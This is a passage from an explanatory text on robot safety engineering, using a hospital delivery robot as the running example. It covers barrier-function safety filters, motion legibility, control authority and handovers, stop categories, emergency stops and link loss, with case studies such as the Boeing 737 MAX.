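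In the delivery robot, the simple controller could be one that only brakes in a straight line. The monitor has to switch to it while braking can still succeed, which at 1.0 m/s means before the gap to the nearest person falls below 2.82 m. If the monitor checks ten times a second, and the reaction time does not already include the wait between checks, the gap can shrink by another 0.26 m before the next check. The designers would then set the switch at about 3.1 m. They have to verify the brake, the timing and the distance sensor, but they don't need to know how the complex controller chooses its route.

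Switching is abrupt, because the robot drives as it likes up to the limit and then brakes hard. A filter based on a *control barrier function* intervenes earlier and more gently. Engineers define a function h of the robot's state and surroundings that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter then permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. A robot that starts in a safe state and always obeys the inequality therefore stays in safe states. The filter usually picks the permitted command closest to the one the controller requested, so a harmless request passes through unchanged.

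Suppose the delivery robot approaches a wall and h is its distance from the wall minus 0.2 m. Its speed is then the rate at which h falls, so the inequality becomes v ≤ γh. With γ = 1 per second, the robot may do 1.0 m/s when it is 1.2 m from the wall, 0.5 m/s at 0.7 m and 0.1 m/s at 0.3 m. Following this limit requires a deceleration of γv, or 1.0 m/s² at first, which is all the brake can provide. With γ = 2 the robot could keep up its speed for longer, but would then need to brake at 2.0 m/s², and the guarantee would be worthless. (The example ignores the reaction time, which would force a lower γ.)

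*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes earlier projects in which researchers added such filters to vision-language-action models at run time without altering the models. It gives collision avoidance as one use. Other rules, such as a rule against spilling things, are much harder to write as a formula, so researchers have also started to learn the filter from data.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports hardware tests of this approach on a robot arm handling a bag. Without a filter, the arm always lifted the bag and spilled it. A switching filter kept the bag lowest but allowed the least movement along the table. Smoother filters based on barrier functions allowed more movement.

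In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), the user states the constraint in ordinary language. A learned critic estimates whether the next action would break it, and if so, a second learned controller takes over. The design resembles simplex, which has a fallback controller because engineers can verify it, but no engineer has verified this one. The design may still be the best available protection against spills, but for keeping clear of people it would be worse than a formula and a brake, which are enough for that task.

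### A filtered arm beside a person

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, applied a barrier function to the separation distance. They used a UR10e industrial arm hanging from the ceiling, a camera system that tracked 18 points on a person's body, and a radar to double-check the person's position. The controller predicted 500 times a second the smallest gap that would occur between the person and the arm if the arm began a worst-case stop. The function h was that gap minus 0.25 m. Unlike the standard calculation, the prediction accounted for the person's acceleration.

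They compared three ways of controlling the arm. The baseline capped its speed with the standard formula and kept it exactly on its planned path. The second controller used the barrier function and let the arm swerve as far as necessary. The third also used the barrier function, but it could slow the arm and kept it within a narrow tube around the path. In simulation, each controller ran a pick-and-place task for 15,000 seconds, a little over four hours, with the same recording of a person's movements.

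| Controller | Laps completed in simulation | Path points reached in simulation | Mean path error on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed cap, fixed path | 41 | 100% | Not applicable |
| Barrier function, free to swerve | 994 | 62.91% | 2.3 cm |
| Barrier function, slowing and tube | 789 | 92.91% | 1.1 cm |

The free-swerving controller completed the most laps but was the hardest to anticipate. Its evasive movements took the arm into the operator's workspace, and Parma and colleagues warned that such detours could confuse the operator or make the arm hit fixed equipment. A filter can keep a robot within a bound by making its motion more erratic. They added a second bound, the tube around the path, largely for that reason.

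The real arm sometimes broke the first bound. In a test of the third controller with live tracking, the predicted gap sometimes fell below 0.25 m while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the person had moved in faster than the arm could reverse. The arm braked, then backed away. Parma and colleagues suggested a larger margin, but they also concluded that the framework "mathematically guarantees safety". That guarantee holds only if some command within the motors' limits always satisfies the inequality, and in those moments none did.

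The computer also failed to find a solution in time in 0.0004% of control cycles, and the arm then repeated its previous command. At 500 cycles a second, that is about seven times an hour. Each lapse lasts two milliseconds, so it hardly matters unless several occur in a row. The experiment tested the filter with a conventional controller, so it does not show how well the filter would restrain a neural network, which might request dangerous movements far more often.

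### Motion that people can anticipate

A nurse in the corridor needs to know which side the robot will pass on, even though she knows nothing about γ. One of the ten challenges that Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues set out in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004) is that people and machines must be mutually predictable to work as a team. The robot therefore also has to predict the nurse well enough to fit in with her.

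Klein, Woods and colleagues saw a conflict between predictability and machine intelligence. People readily entrust tasks to simple mechanisms they understand, but are reluctant to trust complex machines in the same way. A machine that adapts to its users may become harder for them to predict, so they may stop adapting to it. If the delivery robot learned to cut the corner near the pharmacy, staff used to its old route would have to learn the new one, and might collide with the robot before they did.

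In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. A *predictable* motion matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. A *legible* motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly and confidently. The two often conflict. For example, people expect a robot going to a door on the right to head straight there. If it swings to the right early, its path is less predictable but makes its destination clear sooner.

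In their mathematical model, observers expect efficient movement, so a path becomes exponentially less likely as its inefficiency rises. Observers infer the goal by comparing how efficient the path so far would be for each possible destination. Suppose two doors are 10 m ahead of the delivery robot, one 1 m to the left of its centre line and the other 1 m to the right, and inefficiency is measured by path length, with an invented weight of 5 per metre. If the robot drives straight towards the right-hand door, an observer will be 73% sure of its goal when it is halfway down the corridor. If the robot moves right to line up with the door during the first half and then continues straight ahead, the observer will be 87% sure at the same stage. This detour adds only 5 cm to the journey.

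Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa tested the distinction on several hundred people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot or a human actor heading for one of two goals. Some rated how well the movement matched their expectations. Others stopped the video as soon as they felt sure of the goal and named it. The predictable motions matched expectations better, while the legible ones helped people identify the goal. This is good evidence that the two properties differ, but weaker evidence about hospitals, where there are more than two possible destinations and the observer may be busy pushing a bed.

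Designers have to choose between the expected path and the exaggerated turn according to what people already know. The expected path is best for a porter who has just sent the robot to the ward and so knows its goal, but the exaggerated turn helps a visitor who meets it at a junction.

A robot can signal what it is doing in ways other than motion. Donald Norman, a specialist in the design of everyday objects, argued in *How Might Humans Interact with Robots?*, notes for a 2001 conference talk, that people need a good mental model of a robot, including what it is about to do and how far it has got. He described aircraft automation that silently compensated for a growing imbalance until it reached its limit and stopped, leaving the pilot with an unstable aircraft and no warning. A human co-pilot would have mentioned the problem much earlier. Norman also advised against letting a robot speak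 more fluently than it understands, because people judge its abilities by its speech. A robot with a present-day language model can talk intelligently about physical tasks it can't perform.

### What predictability costs

Every bound makes the robot slower or restricts its choices, which can make a hospital's delivery robot less useful for deliveries. Parma and colleagues found that the arm completed 41 laps under the standard speed cap and 789 under the filter with the tube, about nineteen times as many. An operator whose robot was slowed that much would have a strong motive to switch the safety function off.

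The gap also shows that much of the slowdown comes from not knowing what the person is doing. The standard calculation assumes that anyone nearby is walking straight at the robot at 1.6 m/s. A robot that can measure the person's movement needs to slow down less often. However, the better-informed controller was also the one that let the real arm break its margin.

Bricher and Müller obtained a smaller gain under more ordinary conditions. Their KUKA arm tightened three screws on an engine block while a person worked on the same block. Neural networks located the person in camera images, and the arm slowed to a speed at which contact would be tolerable whenever the person came too close. The best network cut cycle time by more than 15% compared with a standard laser scanner and by up to 35% compared with running slowly all the time. They tested each method in ten runs, with a single person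 and a single task, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

A similar saving is possible in the corridor. At 1.0 m/s, the delivery robot covers 60 m in a minute. If it always ran at 0.5 m/s, the trip would take two minutes. If it slowed to that speed only for the 10 m where it met people, the trip would take 70 seconds, a ten-second delay that few ward staff would notice.

The objection is stronger against rules that make the robot's choices predictable. A fixed route is easy to learn, but a robot restricted to one cannot go round a bed that someone has parked in the way. Limits on speed and distance let the robot take any route, including one its makers never imagined, as long as it can stop in time along the way.

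### When the sensors or the model are wrong

The separation distance of 2.8 m depends on the brake, the floor and the person behaving as the designers assumed. If a wet floor halved the robot's deceleration, braking from 1.0 m/s would take two seconds instead of one, and the required distance would rise to 4.9 m. Self-tests can find a failed sensor, but they would not detect a wet floor because it is not a fault in the robot. The designers could have the robot measure its deceleration each time it brakes and use the lowest recent value in the formula. This would protect against gradual wear, but not the first time the robot brakes on a wet floor.

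People can also move faster than the assumed speed. If a child runs at the robot at 3 m/s and the robot starts to react when the child is 2.82 m away, they collide after about 0.74 s, while the robot is still moving at 0.46 m/s. On the invented figures used earlier, this is almost three times the tolerable contact speed.

Errors in locating people matter just as much. In Bricher and Müller's tests, the most accurate network located body parts to within 15 cm in depth when the person was less than 4 m from the camera. At 6 m, errors for some body parts exceeded half a metre, more than twice the delivery robot's margin. The slowest processing added so much delay that a walking person could cover nearly 1.4 m before the arm slowed down. In certain poses, one recognition method did not detect the person at all. Bricher and Müller presented the system as a feasibility study, not a certified safety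 device.

A learned detector therefore brings back some of the uncertainty that the simplex monitor or the filter was meant to remove. Even if the formula is correct and the brake works, both depend on a distance that a neural network has estimated. Designers can allow for a known position error with a larger margin. If the camera misses a person completely, the delivery robot needs another sensor that doesn't fail under the same conditions, such as a laser scanner, or at least a bumper and a speed low enough to make first contact harmless.

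## Who may command the robot, and how control changes hands

*Control authority* is the right to command the robot at a given moment, and the robot's design enforces it. Designers have to decide who may hold this authority, what it covers and how one holder passes it to the next. Even a hospital robot that always stops in time can still take insulin to the wrong ward because it followed the wrong person's order.

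### Roles and ranks

Murphy and Woods wanted robots to respond to people according to their roles, but somebody has to write the roles down. A role's *permissions* are the commands it may give at all. Its *rank* settles which command prevails when two people with permission disagree. An invented scheme for the hospital's delivery robot might start with these permissions:

| Role | Emergency stop | Redirect or hold a delivery | Drive by hand | Change the speed limit or map |
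|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passer-by | Yes | No | No | No |
| Nurse | Yes | Yes, for her own ward's deliveries | Yes, slowly | No |
| Remote supervisor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maintenance technician | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in service mode |

Passers-by may use the emergency stop because anyone may be the first to see a danger, and a needless stop usually costs only a few minutes. The ranking rule could then be:

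1. The robot's safety functions prevail over every command.
2. The robot rejects any command outside the sender's permissions and names a role that could give it.
3. If someone with permission reports a hazard and orders the robot to hold, that order prevails over orders to move.
4. Otherwise, a person beside the robot outranks a person at a distance.
5. If two commands are still level, the robot waits out of the way and asks both senders.

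Suppose the robot arrives at ward 4 with insulin for a patient who has just moved to ward 6. The ward 4 nurse taps her badge on the robot and sends it to ward 6. The remote supervisor, who sees only the day's schedule, orders it back to the pharmacy for its next load. A visitor asks it to wait by the window. The robot rejects the visitor's request because passers-by may not delay a delivery. The nurse and the supervisor both have permission to command it, but it follows the nurse's order because she is beside it. The supervisor sees the nurse's order on the screen and can phone her about it.

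The result changes if the supervisor orders the robot to hold because a pipe has burst outside ward 6. The robot can't detect a wet floor, so the hold prevails even though the nurse normally outranks the supervisor. The patient still needs the insulin, so the nurse must be able to unlock the drawer and carry it there herself. Otherwise, the hold may delay the patient's treatment.

The scheme also depends on the robot correctly identifying who is giving the order. A badge reader is a simple way to do this, but it fails when someone borrows a badge.

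In *Securing the Interface* (2009), Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher at Bielefeld University, proposed testing such rules for *procedural completeness*. Complete rules give each participant an explicit procedure for every combination of conditions that can arise. If the nurse, the supervisor and the visitor can each order the robot to move, order it to hold or say nothing, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations to check. Ladkin described how Bernd Sieker modelled the German regulations for dispatching trains by spoken messages on quiet single-track lines and found situations where they gave no explicit next step. Sieker could fill the gaps with common sense and some interpretation, but a robot's designers cannot count on these.

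### Switches and displays that settle who is in control

Factories use hardware to help control who can command a robot. A *mode selector*, often a key switch, sets an industrial robot to automatic or manual mode. In automatic mode, the arm runs its program, usually with people fenced out. In manual mode, a person moves the arm from a handheld control panel, normally at a reduced speed of no more than 250 mm/s.

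The panel also has an *enabling device*, a switch that the person must hold for the robot to move. It usually has three positions, and the arm can move only while the switch is in the middle one. Letting go stops the arm, and so does squeezing harder, because a frightened person may do either. Holding the switch permits movement, but the person must give a separate command to start it.

While someone controls the arm from the panel, ISO 10218 requires the system to prevent any other source from starting a movement. Local control takes precedence over remote control because the local person may be within the arm's reach. Ladkin passed on a story about a humanoid robot that began to move rapidly in the corner of a room during a technical meeting. A researcher elsewhere was loading new software into it and did not realise that the robot was running the software directly.

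The delivery robot could have an enabling switch in a handle. A nurse would tap her badge, squeeze the switch and steer the robot at up to 0.25 m/s. Letting go should stop the robot without returning it to automatic mode. Otherwise it would drive off whenever she let go to open a door.

Robotaxi companies divide authority by task as well as by place. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that Waymo's remote assistants advise its cars but do not steer them, and that only a separate US team that responds to crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle. All seven companies that the US senator Ed Markey questioned in 2026 said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but according to the Office of Senator Markey, a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim.

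The people involved also need to know who is in control. Pilots have long experienced *mode confusion*, in which they believe the autopilot is in one mode when it is in another. Ladkin proposed that the participants in a task should have views of the situation that don't contradict each other. He noticed that this is not enough, because a pilot who asks "What is it doing now?" has dropped the false belief but still doesn't know what is true. He therefore added that all participants must know the actual values of whatever they need for the task.

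For the delivery robot, those values include who is in control. A sign on its front and the supervisor's screen could both read "Nurse driving". If the radio link fails, the screen should show how old its information is instead of continuing to display the last mode.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 shows what can happen without such a display. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts how one pilot pushed his control stick forward while the other pulled his back. Neither knew what the other was doing, because the sticks gave no physical feedback about the other pilot's actions.

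### A handover, step by step

A *handover* passes control from robot to human, from human to robot or between humans. For example, the delivery robot would need to hand control to the remote supervisor if it could not find a way round a bed parked across the corridor.

Before a robot can ask for help, it has to detect that it needs it. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested alert rules on a walking robot, including one that was triggered when the robot had moved less than 4 cm in over 12 seconds. A shorter wait would produce more false alarms. The supervisor may also notice the problem without an alert, but people differ in how long they wait before stepping in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore tunnels and intervene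 when they thought it was in difficulty. Novices intervened earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot longer to recover on its own.

Next, the robot alerts the supervisor. A sound or vibration works better than a message on a screen. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) reported that drivers took control an average of 1.41 s sooner with either than with a visual alert alone, although few studies had made the comparison.

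A supervisor asked to take over may have been helping another robot, and needs time to understand the situation before acting. The screen should show where the robot is, what blocks it, what it has already tried and what it is carrying. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) describes a driving study in which people generally preferred getting an explanation 30 seconds before the critical situation and the request to take over 15 seconds before it, rather than both at once.

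A human supervisor should take control only after assessing the situation, and only once the robot has reached a safe state. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), experts described this sequence for a self-driving car, starting when the remote operator connects. The robot should remain in control until the supervisor accepts, so that control never lapses. If nobody accepts within a set time, the robot should stay in its safe state and call someone else.

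Finally, both sides confirm the change. The robot displays who now has control, and the supervisor gives a small command and checks that the robot responds. Returning control needs the same care. In the experts' version, the operator guides the car back to a safe state, requests autonomous driving and keeps watching until the connection to the car ends.

### How long people take

Most measurements of takeover time come from cars. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all in driving simulators. Takeover time was measured from the alert, or from the event itself, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies yielded 520 average times, one for each experimental condition, with a mean of 2.72 s, a standard deviation of 1.45 s and a range of 0.69 s to 19.79 s. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so the drivers had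 little reason to hurry.

Holding a phone or other device added an average of 1.33 s to drivers' takeover time. Drivers were a second faster the second time they took over, so an experiment with repeated trials may underestimate how long people will take if they face a handover only once a year.

Designers also have to plan for people who are slower than these averages. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading needed 4.33 s on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 s. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses and are often modelled with a log-normal distribution. If that distribution holds here, about 8% of those drivers would need more than 7 s, a common allowance in experiments, and about 1% would need more than 10 s. Some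 of them could probably have gone faster, because the situation wasn't urgent.

The measured time also ends too early. Liang and colleagues count a takeover as complete at the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The driver may not yet have decided what to do. They therefore define the time that a car should allow as

time budget = takeover time + buffer

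Across the experiments reviewed, takeover time averaged 2.65 s and the buffer averaged 6.00 s. A car travelling at 120 km/h covers about 290 m in the combined 8.65 s. Giving drivers much more time could backfire, because they may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

Researchers disagree about whether urgency shortens takeover times. Zhang and colleagues found average times of 2.25 s when urgency was high and 3.95 s when it was low. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, instead links urgent requests to takeover times 37% longer, possibly because it classified the urgency of the request, while the first analysis classified the urgency of the traffic situation. The second review also associates quick takeovers with harsher acceleration, more weaving and a moderate increase in crashes.

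There is much less evidence on robots other than cars. In the walking-robot study, 20 people remotely supervised a real Boston Dynamics Spot exploring outdoors while also checking labels on photographs. Recovery took an average of 14.0 s after an alert (standard deviation 11.9 s) when fixed rules triggered the alerts, and 11.0 s (standard deviation 10.4 s) with a learned policy that sent alerts only when it predicted that help would be useful. The difference was not statistically significant, and both times include the human's response and the robot's own recovery. The learned policy more clearly reduced interruptions, from 17.0 to 10.7 alerts per ten-minute session. The robot also explored more ground with the learned policy.

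Under the 12-second rule, a stuck robot would have waited roughly 26 s in total before moving usefully again. That would be far too long for a car on a motorway, but the delivery robot can stop before handing over control, so a slow supervisor causes a delay instead of a collision. Its designers need a faster response only where standing still is itself a hazard, such as in front of a fire exit.

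A supervisor's response time also depends on how many other robots need help. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. That may be enough on a normal day, but if a power cut made 300 cars request help at once and each request took 30 seconds to handle, the last cars would wait two minutes. Outsiders cannot calculate the usual wait because, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), none of the seven companies disclosed how often its remote staff intervene. The companies also set their own limits on network delay.

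### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX followed from an unclear division of authority between pilots and software. Boeing had added a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail when a sensor showed the nose pointing too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manual.

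On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor was faulty and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain could reverse the movement with a thumb switch, but MCAS started again five seconds after he released it. He countered it more than 20 times and then gave control to the first officer. The first officer's corrections were shorter, which suggests he had not understood what the captain had been doing. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

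On earlier 737s, pilots could halt a runaway stabiliser by pulling back on the control column. Boeing disabled this cutout for MCAS because MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling back. Pilots could still shut MCAS off with two switches between their seats, so they formally had final authority. But the Lion Air crew had to diagnose a fault in software they had never heard of, amid false warnings about speed and altitude.

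By the time of the second crash, in March 2019, pilots knew about MCAS. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used the two switches to stop MCAS, but the switches also cut off the electric motor that could have returned the stabiliser to a safe angle. The aircraft was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the backup wheel by hand. They restored the power, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

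Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator. The revised MCAS compares readings from both sensors and activates only once for each event. It can no longer move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract by pulling on the column.

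### When the human should not have the last word

Murphy and Woods disagreed that a human should always be able to overrule the machine, though these crashes could suggest it. The delivery robot's braking shows why. If the robot drove at 1.0 m/s towards a person 2.82 m away who was walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, they would meet in about 1.1 s unless it braked. The average driver in Zhang and colleagues' review took more than twice that long to respond. A remote supervisor who could cancel the braking would rarely have time to do so for a good reason, and could easily do it by mistake.

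Airbus aircraft apply the same principle. Elish describes how, in the mode called Normal Law, the flight computer overrides any pilot command that would stall the aircraft, meaning its wings would lose lift. The protection depends on working sensors. On Flight 447, ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the aircraft switched to Alternate Law, which has no such safeguard. One of the pilots then pulled the nose up into a stall.

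The stall warning made matters worse. It stopped when the nose was so high that the computer rejected the readings as invalid, and it sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

When a sensor becomes unreliable, designers must therefore choose whether to keep the limit in force. Keeping it may cause the machine to act on false data, as MCAS did, while removing it makes the human take over at a difficult moment with less help. A second, independent sensor can reveal that something is wrong, but designers still have to decide what the machine should do then.

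A slow robot, unlike an airliner, can let a person overrule its sensors at a restricted speed. Suppose a smear on the delivery robot's scanner looks like a person just ahead, and the robot will not move away from a fire exit. The nurse could squeeze the enabling switch and drive it clear at 0.25 m/s, a speed at which she can see where it is going and it stops within 8 cm.

### The moral crumple zone

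A right to override can also expose the person who holds it to blame. Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a human who takes the blame for an automated system they had only limited control over. The human protects the technology's reputation by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver behind the wheel was supposed to take over in an emergency, but video showed her looking down shortly before the impact. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and declined to rule out charges against the driver. A preliminary federal report later described how the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's built-in safety features, which might have braked in time, were disabled whenever Uber's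 software was driving.

The safety driver's inattention contributed to the death, but Elish argues that people who design a system in which a human must watch for hours and then act within seconds have also contributed. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and give the pilot final authority over its operation, even though software now does much of the flying. Elish concluded that responsibility had stayed with the pilot while control had spread across the system.

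Safety rules could make handover time a design requirement. The maker would have to state how many seconds the human gets to take control and show that this is enough. If the robot's log then recorded a shorter warning, the maker would be at fault, not the supervisor.

However, stating a time can also help shift blame onto the human. Elish notes that under certification rules an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take control. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame. Boeing's four-second assumption had a similar effect, because the company was counting on a quick response.

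The requirement therefore has to specify what share of handovers must succeed, as well as the time allowed. The delivery robot's maker could test this with ordinary supervisors who are busy with other robots and don't know a test is coming. If 99 in 100 supervisors must resolve the problem safely in the time allowed, a design that only the quickest can handle will fail. Where a supervisor can't realistically respond in time, as when someone steps in front of the robot, the maker cannot count the supervisor as a safeguard.

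Elish's cases do not show how often people blame the wrong person. She chose well-known accidents and studied mainly how the press and public, rather than courts, assigned responsibility. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after technicians rapidly entered an incorrect series of commands. The press blamed the computer, and patients sued the manufacturer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the software.

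## Stopping, cancelling and undoing what a robot does

A nurse with control authority over the delivery robot may want to stop it, cancel its task or reverse what it has done. Stopping ends the robot's motion, which she needs if it is about to run over someone's foot, but an emergency stop would also leave the insulin it is carrying in the corridor. Cancelling withdraws the task. If the patient has gone home, she wants the robot to give up the delivery in an orderly way and take the insulin back to the pharmacy. Reversing restores an earlier state, which she wants if the robot has already unloaded the insulin on the wrong ward.

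### Stopping and cutting the power

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. They differ in when the motors lose power.

| Stop category | How the machine comes to rest | Power to the motors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Uncontrolled, by brakes or friction | Off at once |
| 1 | Controlled, with the motors helping to brake | Off once the machine is still |
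| 2 | Controlled, with the motors helping to brake | Stays on and holds the position |

A category 0 stop depends on the least equipment, but nothing steers the machine while it slows down. According to the *Glossary* of the manufacturer Universal Robots, an arm in a category 0 stop can leave its programmed path because each joint brakes as fast as it can, whereas in a category 1 stop it stays on the path. An arm reaching between two posts could therefore hit one of them in a category 0 stop. The company uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or detects a fault, category 1 for emergency stops and category 2 for protective stops.

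Cutting a motor's power doesn't by itself brake it. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* describes "safe torque off", a function built into motor drives that produces a category 0 stop. The motor then coasts, and the function is meant to prevent an unintended start, not to stop a moving motor. If only rolling resistance slowed the delivery robot, at perhaps 0.1 m/s², it would coast for 5 m from its usual 1.0 m/s, and on a ramp it might not stop at all. Designers therefore often fit spring-applied brakes that electric power holds open, so cutting the power also applies them.

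Cutting a robot's power does not remove all its energy. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for US workplace inspectors, lists springs, capacitors and pressurised cylinders as places where dangerous energy can remain. It also warns that an arm may drop on a worker if a hydraulic line bursts.

A category 2 stop suits a robot that is holding something up. Rainbow Robotics' *stop category* describes an arm that stops, keeps its motors on and monitors its position. If the position changes, the arm switches to a category 0 stop. After a category 2 stop, people can use the arm again as soon as the danger has passed, without the restart that a category 0 or 1 stop requires.

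### Emergency stops, protective stops and restarting

A person triggers an emergency stop, while the robot's safety system triggers a protective stop. In ABB's *Safety manual for robot*, for example, a sensor that detects people can send a signal to a safety input on the robot's controller, which starts a protective stop. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. Both stops must also end other hazardous functions in the robot's work area, so stopping a welding robot should also turn off its torch.

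IEC 60204-1 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because the motors must have no power at the end of it. An emergency-stop button helps only if someone notices the danger and can reach it in time. The EU's older machinery rules don't require the button in two cases, according to European Commission guidance (2015). One is when it would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not stop the machine any sooner.

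An emergency-stop button stays down until someone releases it. Releasing it must not restart the robot, only allow someone to restart it with a separate command. Suppose a child's shoe gets caught under the delivery robot and a nurse presses the button. While the child's mother kneels behind the robot to free the shoe, a porter arrives from the other side, sees a stopped robot and releases the button. If this restarted the robot, it could injure both mother and child. Techman Robot's *Safety Manual* tells users to make sure that no hazard remains before they release the button, but the porter could easily believe he had done so. A separate start command gives him, or the people on the floor, another chance to notice the mistake.

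On Techman Robot's arms, the user can choose whether the robot resumes automatically after a protective stop or waits for someone to press a button. Resuming automatically is reasonable if the sensor covers the whole danger zone all the time. The delivery robot's scanner can detect a patient standing in the robot's way, so the robot can resume once she has moved. A light curtain across the entrance to a factory cell detects a worker walking through it but not one already standing inside. If the arm resumed as soon as the curtain was clear, it would start moving with the worker next to it.

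### Why the stop needs its own hardware

People often press the stop button because the software driving the robot has gone wrong. The program may have frozen, an attacker may have taken it over, or a learned model may have misclassified a person as a shadow. If the button only sent a message to that program, the same failure could also keep the button from working. The stop circuit should therefore act directly on the brakes and the motors' power supply.

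ABB's *Overview of robot stopping functions* lists several hardware stops, all with two channels. Each channel is a separate circuit that can stop the robot on its own, so a broken wire or stuck relay in one doesn't disable the stop. If the two channels give different signals, one has probably failed. On Techman's arms, such a mismatch alone triggers a category 1 stop.

The drawback of independent hardware is that a simple circuit cannot take the task into account and may cut the power at a bad moment. Designers can compromise by letting the software brake the robot smoothly while separate hardware checks that it does. The simplest check is a timer. The delivery robot normally stops in 1.2 s, so the hardware could cut the power and apply the brake 1.5 s after someone presses the button. But if the software had frozen, the robot would travel 1.5 m before the brake came on and another 0.5 m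 while braking, 2.0 m in all.

A better check compares the robot's speed with the speed it should have. After 0.3 s, the robot should have slowed to 0.9 m/s. If it is still moving at 1.0 m/s, the hardware can apply the brake at once, and the robot stops within 0.8 m of where it was when someone pressed the button. This check requires the hardware to measure speed itself, because a frozen program might keep reporting an old value.

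### Stopping from a distance and losing the link

The delivery robot's onboard stop brings it to rest in 0.7 m, including 0.5 m of braking. If a remote supervisor's stop command takes effect 0.8 s after she presses the button, the robot travels 0.8 m before it starts braking and 1.3 m in total. To stop remotely within 0.7 m, it would have to travel at no more than 0.63 m/s.

The supervisor also has to notice the danger. If she needed 2.72 s, the average for drivers taking over a car, the robot would travel about 4.0 m after the danger appeared. A remote stop is therefore useful only against hazards that develop slowly, such as a robot heading towards a flooded corridor.

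A stop command may also fail to reach the robot. The usual solution is for the control unit to send a short signal several times a second, and for the robot to stop if too long passes without one. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time, if the driver loses control, or if the machine detects a fault in a safety-related part.

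The regulation leaves the length of the wait to the designers. Suppose the control unit sends ten signals a second and the robot waits for 0.5 s. After the last signal, the robot may travel 0.5 m while waiting, 0.2 m while reacting and 0.5 m while braking, or 1.2 m in total. A shorter wait reduces this distance but causes needless stops. If the network loses one signal in 100 at random and the robot stops at every missing signal, it will stop about every ten seconds. If it stops only after five missing signals in a row, it will stop about once in 30 years. Real losses come in clusters, for example behind a thick wall, so the designers would have to measure them in the building itself.

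Stopping at once is often the wrong response when an autonomous robot loses radio contact. The metal walls of a lift can block radio signals, so a delivery robot that stopped whenever it lost contact might do so on every ride. Its sensors and brakes work just as well without the link, so it could drive out of the lift, continue slowly to a marked waiting place and call for help if the link was still down after a few minutes. A robot that a supervisor was steering by hand has to stop first, because nobody is steering it any more.

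Under the regulation, an autonomous mobile machine must carry out its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is giving it orders remotely. It must also be unable to operate when its remote supervision function is inactive. Read strictly, this would forbid the ride in the lift. But the regulation defines supervision as "non permanent" surveillance, which suggests a short gap is acceptable, though the provision sets no limit in seconds.

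Restoring the link also creates a hazard. If the supervisor pressed "go" while the robot was out of contact, the command might arrive two minutes later, when a patient is leaning on the robot. Commands should therefore have an expiry time, and the robot should discard any that arrive too late. Restoring the link, like releasing an emergency-stop button, should allow the robot to move again but should not start it moving.

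### Cancelling a task

Cancellation happens in the robot's ordinary software, so it is less dependable than an emergency stop, but it can take account of the task. ROS 2, a widely used framework for robot software, has a standard procedure for it. Programmers write a long task, such as a delivery, as an *action*. One program, the client, sends a goal, and another, the server, carries it out. While the server is working, the goal's status is "executing". Cancelling it takes several steps:

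1. The client sends a request to cancel.
2. The server accepts or rejects the request. In the Python version of ROS 2, it rejects every request unless the programmer has written something else.
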